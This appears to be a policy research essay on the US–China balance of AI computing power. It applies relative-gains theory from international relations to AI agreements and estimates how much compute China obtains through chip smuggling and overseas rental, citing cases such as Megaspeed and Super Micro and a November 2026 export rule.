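The American companies also show that a moderate advantage in compute does not guarantee a better model. Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of AI capabilities, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model roughly tied it that month. Anthropic may have narrowed the compute gap by then, because its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year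 and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This case is weak evidence against the importance of compute, but it suggests that counting chips cannot predict which of two developers will have the better model when their compute is within a factor of two.

Chip counts also leave out the skill of researchers, the quality of training data and how widely people use the models. Revenue gives some indication of use. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese companies give away many of their models, so revenue probably understates how many people use them. Military strength is even harder to infer from chip counts, because a chip that selects advertisements adds as much to the total as one that analyses satellite images for an army, and an army may need only a small share of the country's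 chips.

### Why chips are harder to count than warheads or ships

Governments have based agreements on imperfect counts before. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, even though a bomber could carry several. Both governments agreed to this inaccurate rule because they could check the number of bombers.

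Warships are a closer comparison because they vary so much. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each signatory's battleships. Like H100e, tonnage adds up unequal things by a single property, and it left out the accuracy of a ship's guns and the training of its crew. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, so navies competed to build them. An agreement that capped only H100e could similarly push countries toward chips with modest speed and very fast memory. The H20 shows that a company can design such a chip when the rules reward it.

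But chips are small enough to smuggle and can be rented by the hour from another country, whereas battleships were hard to hide and took years to build. The total also changes quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 70 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that Chinese users could access.

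### How much precision the number deserves

ChinaTalk is confident that its estimate is correct to within an order of magnitude, but would be very surprised if it were much more accurate than that. It also published a separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need, that gave nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but two estimates with such wide errors could agree by luck. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case.

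Official figures would not necessarily settle the matter. A reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, but the reader did not say how many bits the numbers in those operations had. The total would be about 1.6 million H100e if they had 16 bits and about 0.8 million if they had 8.

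A reasonable estimate is that the United States has roughly five to fifteen times as much compute as China. A more exact ratio, such as 7.2 to one, can describe one dataset but not the real balance between the countries.

An estimate this rough can still guide policy when every plausible value supports the same decision. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, equivalent to about a million H100e. That many chips would increase China's compute by 56 percent using ChinaTalk's lowest estimate of China's existing compute, and by 21 percent using its highest. Officials do not need a better count to know that the sales would matter, even if they disagree about whether to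 allow them.

Small changes are harder to measure. If China's share appears to rise from 10 to 12 percent in a year, the cause could be new chips, better data or a different assumption about smuggling. A treaty that fixed each country's share would need inspectors who could detect a breach of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, but ChinaTalk's highest estimate for China is more than two and a half times its lowest.

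## Why would a lead that looks measurable and lasting make states seek relative gains?

A government can roughly measure its lead in compute, but this does not explain why it would turn down an agreement that leaves it better off. International relations scholars debated such refusals in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly over trade and alliances. Their theories give good reason to expect a lasting lead to make a state harder to bargain with. The case that a measurable lead does the same is much weaker, because some agreements are also easier to reach when both sides can measure the balance between them.

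### Grieco's formula

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Scholars known as neoliberal institutionalists accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder, but argued that international institutions could help states cooperate. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states worry even about partners who keep their promises, because a partner may gain more from a deal than they do and become a threat later. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from gaining relative power.

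Grieco expressed this as a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose V is 10 and W is 16. If k is 0.5, the state subtracts 3 from its payoff, leaving 7, so it accepts. If k is 2, it subtracts 12, leaving −2, so it refuses, and the two countries together lose 26 units of benefit. The state is indifferent when k is about 1.67. The partner would accept at any k because the gap is in its favor.

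A small transfer could make this deal acceptable. If the partner handed over 0.5, the payoffs would be 10.5 and 15.5, and the state with a k of 2 would value the deal at 0.5 instead of −2. So a gap in gains stops an agreement only if the partner cannot or will not compensate for it. Compensation is probably easier in a dispute over customs duties than in one over AI chips, because money does not make up for a weaker military position unless the state can use it to restore that position.

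Lieshout (1992) objects in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco overlooked the status quo, because a state should compare a deal with what will happen without one. It may hate to see an ally profit more from an alliance, but it will still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same applies to an agreement about AI accidents that yields 10 and 16 as before, if each country expects to lose 20 without it. Having no agreement is then worth −20 at any k, because both countries lose equally. The state with a k of 2 values the agreement at −2, which is far better than −20, so it signs. A strong concern for relative gains therefore blocks a safety agreement mainly when a government thinks the danger is small or expects its rival to suffer most of it.

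### What makes a gap dangerous

Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, but the formula does not explain why it is high in one case and low in another. If a state refuses a good deal, an analyst can always conclude that its k was high, but this does not explain the refusal. According to *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, both camps accepted that concern about relative gains varies with circumstances, but neither thought this undermined its conclusions.

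Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain why states' concern for relative gains varies. In his game-theoretic model, it depends on the constraints they face. A blog essay about his work, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), compares this with how economists study firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want to maximize profit, even though they behave differently. Likewise, a state that wants only to be safe and prosperous may ignore a rival's gains in one setting and fear them in another.

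Powell argues that a gap matters when the side that is ahead can later use it without losing too much. A rival's extra gains are harmless if it would lose more by attacking than it could win. An AI lead that let a country break into its rival's networks at little risk would therefore matter more than a larger lead that it could use only by risking nuclear retaliation.

A large gap in power can be fairly safe. Powell (1996) traces the risk of war to a mismatch between how power is distributed and how benefits are divided. If a state has 70 percent of the power and already gets about 70 percent of what is in dispute, it has little to win by fighting. By this reasoning, an American lead in AI would cause more trouble if it grew quickly, because borders, trade rules and spheres of influence would still reflect the older balance of power.

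### Two rivals, and the trade between them

Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less among many. Suppose the deal in the earlier example still gives the two states 10 and 16, but three other rivals stay outside it and get nothing. If the state that gets 10 compares itself with the average of its four rivals, W is now 4. With a k of 2, it values the deal at 22, because it has fallen behind one rival but moved ahead of three.

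Extra countries make this difference only if the state sees them as serious rivals, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. American officials who worry about losing the lead are usually worried about China, so the AI contest is close to the case in which Snidal expects the most harm. Lieshout points out that members of a small group notice when somebody breaks an agreement, so two rivals can police a deal more easily than ten could. But two rivals also have more reason to refuse the deal.

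Joanne Gowa, who studies the politics of trade, explained why a government may object to sales that profit its own companies. Trade makes both countries richer, and each can spend part of its gains on its armed forces. Gowa called this military effect a security externality because it affects people who are not party to the sale. Since trade with a rival strengthens a threat rather than a friend, she expected freer trade within alliances than across them.

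Trade in AI chips contributes to military power unusually directly, because businesses and armies can use the same chips. When Nvidia sets the price of a chip for a Chinese customer, it considers its costs and what the customer will pay, but not the risk to American forces. Gowa's argument can therefore justify an export control even where the American seller gains more money than the Chinese buyer. It also explains why Washington might treat a sale to China differently from an identical sale to Japan.

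### What measurement changes

A state that cares only about absolute gains has to estimate only its own payoff, but one that cares about the gap also has to estimate its rival's, and the errors can add up. If the payoffs of 10 and 16 in the example could each be off by 4, the true gap could be anywhere from −2 to 14, and officials could not be sure who gained more. A good count of chips narrows that range and lets officials estimate how much a concession would change the gap.

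The effect of being able to measure a lead is weaker than it may seem, because nothing in Grieco's theory implies that better measurement by itself makes a state more sensitive to gaps. In his formula, a state that expects a gap of 6 subtracts the same amount whether its estimate is precise or vague. A cautious government that cannot measure the gap might even assume the worst and refuse to cooperate.

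Measurement probably matters more in domestic politics. Critics can attack an agreement more easily for cutting the country's lead from tenfold to sevenfold than for weakening its position in some way nobody can specify. It also matters whether officials count chips or shares of chips. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that when states divide a good, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. The United States and China can both have more chips next year than this year, but their shares of the world's chips cannot add up to more than 100 percent. An official who follows shares will therefore see every Chinese gain as somebody else's loss, even in a year when American compute doubles.

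### What durability changes

Durability has a more direct effect because a lasting lead gives its holder time to turn it into weapons, wealth or a further lead. Powell's condition concerns later use, so a gap that closes before anyone can use it should not worry either side.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. It is only an illustration, and none of these theorists proposed the numbers. Suppose a gap is worth 1 a year at its present size and shrinks at a constant rate, and its holder discounts future benefits at 5 percent a year. The half-life is the number of years the gap takes to shrink by half, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The value of the gap today is then:

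value = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.693 ÷ half-life)

| Half-life of the gap | Value today |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 5.3 |
| 10 years | 8.4 |
| The gap never shrinks | 20 |

A lead with a half-life of five years is worth about four times as much as one with a half-life of one year. At a discount rate of 20 percent, it is worth only about 2.6 times as much, so leaders who think mainly about the next election will probably care less about how long the lead lasts.

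These values can turn an acceptable deal into an unacceptable one. Suppose a limit on AI training would make each country safer by 10 and immediately close a gap worth 2 a year to the leader. Closing the gap counts as an extra gain for the rival, and the leader's sensitivity to such gains, k, is 1.5. If the gap has a half-life of one year, the rival's extra gain is 2.7 and the leader values the deal at about 6. If the half-life is five years, the extra gain is 10.6 and the leader values the deal at about −6, even though the danger, the present gap and k are the same. The leader would reject the deal if the half-life were longer than about 2.8 years.

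The calculation assumes that the gap is useful every year in proportion to its size. It might instead matter only once, when a new AI capability decides a contest. If that happens in one year, a half-life of five years leaves 87 percent of the gap and a half-life of one year leaves 50 percent. The relative difference is much larger if it happens in five years, when the figures are 50 percent and 3 percent. A government's beliefs about when AI will be decisive can therefore matter as much as its beliefs about how long the lead will last.

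Concessions can also weaken a state in the next round of bargaining. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide territory again and again. Each state's share in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In the simplest case, where the chance equals the share, his equations imply that the state facing demands gives up this fraction of the territory in each round:

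concession = c(1 − δ)²

Here c is that state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. A state that gives the future more weight concedes less in each round. Suppose c is 1, which equals the benefit of holding all the territory for one round. A state with a δ of 0.9 then concedes 1 percent of the territory in each round, and a state with a δ of 0.95 concedes 0.25 percent.

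Compute resembles territory in this respect, because a country can use today's AI to help build tomorrow's. Fearon also found that concessions lead to a stable division if a small gain improves the odds of winning only slightly, but that the weaker state gradually loses nearly everything if the effect is large. War becomes possible when one gain produces a sudden jump in the odds, as control of the far bank of a river might. A government that expects a small lead in AI to snowball, or expects one capability to produce such a jump, has reason to refuse even minor concessions.

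### Can a secure leader afford to be generous?

Lieshout argues that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps. He assumes that each extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty, which should also apply to security. A country with ten times its rival's compute might hardly care if the rival gained a little. On this view, a lasting lead should make its holder more generous, but the argument about chips implies the opposite.

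A leading state's willingness to make a concession depends mainly on whether the concession reduces its lead. Washington could set up a hotline with Beijing or share research on preventing accidents without giving up any chips, so a secure leader could easily agree to either. Selling advanced chips or capping training runs would shrink the advantage that made the leader feel secure. Feith claims that the American lead will last only if policy preserves it. Such a lead could be lasting without being secure. A government that believes him should be reluctant to compromise on compute, even if it is flexible about most other things.

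Lieshout also argues that a state in a favorable position suffers less for its mistakes, so it is less likely to correct its false beliefs about the world. A country with a large lead could therefore keep believing in its lead for some time after the lead had begun to shrink.

### How a shared count can help

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a settlement could spare both the costs. Suppose two states are dividing $100. They can also fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

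Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree about the odds of winning a war. They disagree because each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia made no real concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, and the two countries went to war in 1904.

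A compute count that both governments trusted would reduce this problem. Washington and Beijing could at least agree on who was ahead and roughly by how much, and inspectors could use the same methods to check a limit. Measurement can therefore support an agreement, which is a serious objection to treating it as a cause of rivalry. But the benefit is limited because a count gives little information about unreleased models, plans for cyberattacks or a government's willingness to take risks.

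Counting does not solve the other main problem that Fearon identifies, which is that states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. A lead that will keep growing creates this problem even if two governments have perfect figures and agree on the present balance and how it will shift. A deal can still fail because the side that expects to be stronger cannot convince the other that it won't use its new strength to demand more.

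### Why a closing lead can cause haste

In the calculation above, a short half-life makes the leader more willing to sign, but the leader can only accept or refuse. In reality, it could also use its advantage before losing it. Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because the rising state cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

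A government whose lead in AI is shrinking has less drastic options. It could tighten export controls before its rival learned to make the chips, or rush toward a capability it expected to be decisive. It could also use its remaining bargaining strength to get a treaty on good terms. The treaty is attractive only if the government thinks its rival will keep to it after catching up, so reliable inspection would be especially valuable when a lead is shrinking. Without inspection, expecting the lead to disappear soon may do as much damage as expecting it to last.

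### The side that is behind can refuse too

Beijing could refuse to freeze each country's compute at today's levels for the same reason Grieco gives for a leading state's refusals: the freeze would preserve a gap that China might otherwise close. China's leaders would have much to lose if they expect to catch up in five years, but little if they expect to stay behind anyway, in which case the freeze might even keep the gap from growing.

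A freeze is therefore easiest to negotiate when the leader expects its advantage to shrink and the other side expects it to last, and hardest when both are optimistic. If the Americans expect to keep their lead and the Chinese expect to erase it, Washington has little reason to offer better terms than the present ratio, and Beijing has little reason to accept that ratio. This resembles Fearon's example of two states that are both certain of victory, except that here they disagree about the future balance of compute.

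States sometimes accept an unfavorable status quo. In 1993 India signed an agreement with China that reaffirmed a border situation China had largely imposed after 1962. The blog essay on Powell's work counts this as a relative loss for India, because India claimed more than it got. But a border can stay fixed for decades without making the weaker side weaker. A frozen ratio of compute would be harder to accept if the leader could use its larger share to improve its AI faster every year.

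### Which leads should hurt cooperation most?

A lead that is easy to measure and expected to close soon should do the least harm, as long as nobody thinks it will be decisive before then. The leader gives up little by signing an agreement, and each side can check whether the other is complying. If the lead is short but hard to measure, governments are more likely to act hastily, because each can overestimate what it would gain by acting first.

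Lasting leads make cooperation harder whether or not they can be measured, because the leader has a strong reason to refuse any deal that would shrink its lead. If both sides can measure the lead accurately, they could still agree to limits that keep the existing ratio between them. If neither side can measure it, even those limits are difficult, because nobody can establish the ratio or detect a breach.

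The theory suggests that the worst case lies between these two, when the leader is confident that it can measure its advantage and that the advantage will last, but its rival disputes both points. Officials in the leading country can then say how much of their lead each concession would give up, but the two governments have no agreed figure to negotiate from or verify. Estimates of the American lead in compute come close to creating this situation, because they are good enough to show who is ahead but too rough to base a treaty on.

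## How much computing power does China get through smuggling and rental?

Smuggling and rental probably supply about half of the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use. They are also the main reason estimates of China's compute are so rough, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips. How long the United States can keep its lead in chips therefore depends partly on how well it can close these two routes.

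### How the two routes work

Smuggling usually begins with an order that looks legal. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could generally buy advanced Nvidia chips without an American licence if it had no Chinese parent. The company, or a broker working with it, could then send servers containing the chips to Hong Kong or mainland China under a false description. In October 2026, Malaysian officials reported intercepting $12.2 million of AI servers bound for another Asian country, with papers that described them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

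Court records in an American case offer some evidence of how brokers recruit. Fortune (2026) reports that a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a message in March 2024 seeking people who could find buyers or a front company. His business partner allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Selling the chips inside China is not a crime, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so resellers there can advertise. Their prices can reach one and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

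In rental, also called remote access, a Chinese company pays to use chips in servers abroad, so no chips need to be smuggled. The company sends its data and programs over the internet and can download the finished model. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this was generally legal until November 2026 if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

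A Chinese company could thus rent a chip in Malaysia but needed a licence to buy one there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, confirmed this requirement in guidance issued in May 2026. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop their existing work.

### Megaspeed and Super Micro

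Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and American officials suspect that it also smuggled some. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 through November 2025, according to reporting that Grunewald summarises. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

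Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

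American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterward. Both statements can be true, because Megaspeed also appears to have bought from a separate server maker.

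The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) confirms that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. As of 11 November, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro, a large American server maker, with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of AI servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. One of the three is a co-founder of the company. The indictment does not name Super Micro itself, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI reports that prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million of the servers in China, all from April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for the same two months.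 Prosecutors also allege elsewhere in the indictment that most of the servers the buyer ordered went to China through brokers, so Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers arrived there.

Most of the known cases are still accusations that courts have not tested. One exception is the case involving a company called Hao Global, in which a plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 H100s. The head of Aperia, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

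### Why sellers and officials miss cases

A seller often deals only with the first buyer, and it earns the same whether the servers stay in Bangkok or go on to Shenzhen. Grunewald writes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. The Super Micro servers reportedly went to OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred. The seller could have worked this out but had little commercial reason to do so.

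Inspectors can also check for the wrong thing. Epoch quotes reporting that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch nonetheless lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

BIS has to catch the smuggling that sellers miss, but it has too few people to follow chips through several countries after a sale. It relied on Nvidia to audit Megaspeed, Nvidia's own customer. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and the case was still open two years later. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad in August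 2026, although the practice was already well known.

The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. One method is to send a chip a coded request and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A computer in Singapore could use this test to confirm that a nearby chip is not in mainland China. The test would help against smuggling but not rental, because it doesn't show who is using the chip.

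### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling into China combines two models of the same quantity. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so researchers can count the chips at either point.

The first model starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Megaspeed and Super Micro account for about nine tenths of that. In simplified form, the calculation is:

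smuggled compute = alleged compute × share of it that is real ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If three quarters of the alleged Super Micro compute, half of the alleged Megaspeed compute and all of the rest reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which lowers the total to about 150,000. It then divides by an assumed detection rate, which has a median near 25 percent and a 90 percent interval from 10 to 80 percent. A rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000 H100e, 10 percent gives about 1.5 million, and 80 percent gives about 190,000. Epoch's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range.

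Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch drew on detection rates from studies of tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. Officials may also know of cases that the public does not. BIS, for example, had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the suspected buyer long before the indictment appeared.

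The second model multiplies the number of chip vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspaper investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 vendors. For that year, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. It then adds about a fifth to cover chips that users import without a vendor. Through 2025, this model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

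Combining the models gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's, excluding what Chinese firms rent abroad. The combined interval is narrower than either model's because averaging cancels some of the error. It is probably too narrow, since both models use some of the same cases and rely on the same kind of investigative reporting.

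Later news could lower or raise the estimate. If Nvidia has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the simplified calculation gives about 440,000 H100e instead of 610,000. But Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two unnamed sources, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China in deals worth at least $7.5 billion. That is about half of all the chips in Epoch's estimate. The report is unproven, and some of those chips may also be counted in the Megaspeed figures.

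Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk added its own figure for 2025.

| | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled through 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | No estimate | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's figure | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
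| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

Epoch's count of smuggled chips through 2025 is about 23 percent higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its total in H100 equivalents is 47 percent higher, mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch modeled the resale market largely as CNAS had. All three leave out smuggled memory and the processors that TSMC made for Huawei through a proxy.

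### Trade and procurement records

Customs data provide a check on smuggling estimates without assuming a detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese customs, since China does not ban the sale of these chips.

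If the whole $3.2 billion gap were servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e. That is plausible for one route if Epoch's total is roughly right. But some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips, and customs officials in two countries can classify the same goods differently, as happened in the American and Taiwanese records for July 2025. The gap may also include servers from cases that Epoch had already counted.

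Procurement and shipping records show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its records are good evidence that these routes exist, but they cannot support an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips.

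The Chinese military has also advertised for restricted chips. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. Military buyers asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Costello concluded that export controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military's access. The records do not support a conclusion that strong because, as The Wire China points out, they do not show whether restricted chips arrived.

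### How much compute China rents

Rental probably gives China more computing power than smuggling does, and it is harder to measure. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use the equivalent of about 1,026,000 H100 chips abroad, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, added ranges for data centers elsewhere, and scaled up the result to allow for unreported deals. The four major American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

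King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates lower and upper bounds on how much computing power Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. Those companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold since 2022, and American AI labs rent much of that. Chinese firms could in theory be using up to 9 million H100e of the rest, and King's lower bound is 670,000. The upper bound is far above any likely figure because the data centers have many other customers, but public data cannot rule it out.

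Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute", with the rest coming from chips that China bought legally or made itself. ChinaTalk's median estimates of 452,000 smuggled and 1,026,000 rented H100 equivalents give a similar share, 52 percent of a total of 2.8 million. The share would be 37 percent if both figures were at the bottom of their ranges and 70 percent if both were at the top. About half is therefore a reasonable central guess, and a better count of rented chips would improve it more than another smuggling case would.

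The time signals take to travel between China and a data center abroad probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs. Nearly all the communication that has to be fast during training takes place among chips inside the data center, so it matters little whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay, but a reader of its article disagreed and thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Rented chips are spread across many separate places, however, and a developer cannot easily combine them in one run.

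### The rule of 19 November 2026

The American government restricted Chinese firms' rental of compute with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written this way. BIS did not say how much compute Chinese firms were renting, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes.

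The rule controls the movement of chips, not rental contracts. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the Commerce Department's performance scale, counting all such customers of the data center together.

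The threshold equals about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would exceed it several times over. Cloud companies cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across connected sites, because the rule adds up the compute of linked data centers. Supplying the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate without crossing the threshold would take about 1,350 unlinked data centers.

Data centers that already supplied this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the seller reports the transaction. A separate exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user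 sees.

That exception may be hard to police, because a chip used to recommend videos can later be used to train a language model. The test of what an exporter "knows" is also difficult to apply, because a Chinese company could rent through a firm whose ownership is hard to trace, much as smugglers buy through front companies. BIS would need more investigators to detect this. The threat of future restrictions also does little to deter an owner that already has all the chips it wants.

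Data centers inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, since a chip that never leaves the country is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that addresses remote access directly, passed the House 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found the government's aims unclear that January, when Congress was moving to restrict rental while Commerce was reopening sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

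Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centers full of American chips also run Chinese models for non-Chinese customers. An American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers is not supplying compute to a Chinese company, so the rule probably does not apply. This spreads Chinese models without using China's own supply of chips, but it does not give Chinese developers more chips for training.

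### What smuggling and rental do to an American lead

Smuggling and rental cut the American lead in computing power by about half, but it remains large. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would have about 1.4 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production alone, and smuggling and rental raise that to 2.8 million. If the United States has 75 percent of the world's 20 million, its advantage over China falls from about eleven to one to about five to one. If the November rule ended all rental, China's total would fall by more than a third, but the United States cannot recall smuggled chips.

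The effect on a lead in time is smaller but may matter more. Doubling a model's training compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 56 percent, according to the relationship that Mertens and colleagues found. Compute behind notable AI systems has doubled about every six months, so a developer with half the compute would be roughly six months behind on that trend. Smuggling and rental could therefore have cut the American lead by roughly half a year, if Chinese developers used the same share of the extra chips for training as they did of their other chips. Rented chips probably contribute more than smuggled ones, because they are often the newest models and are already installed together in working data centers.

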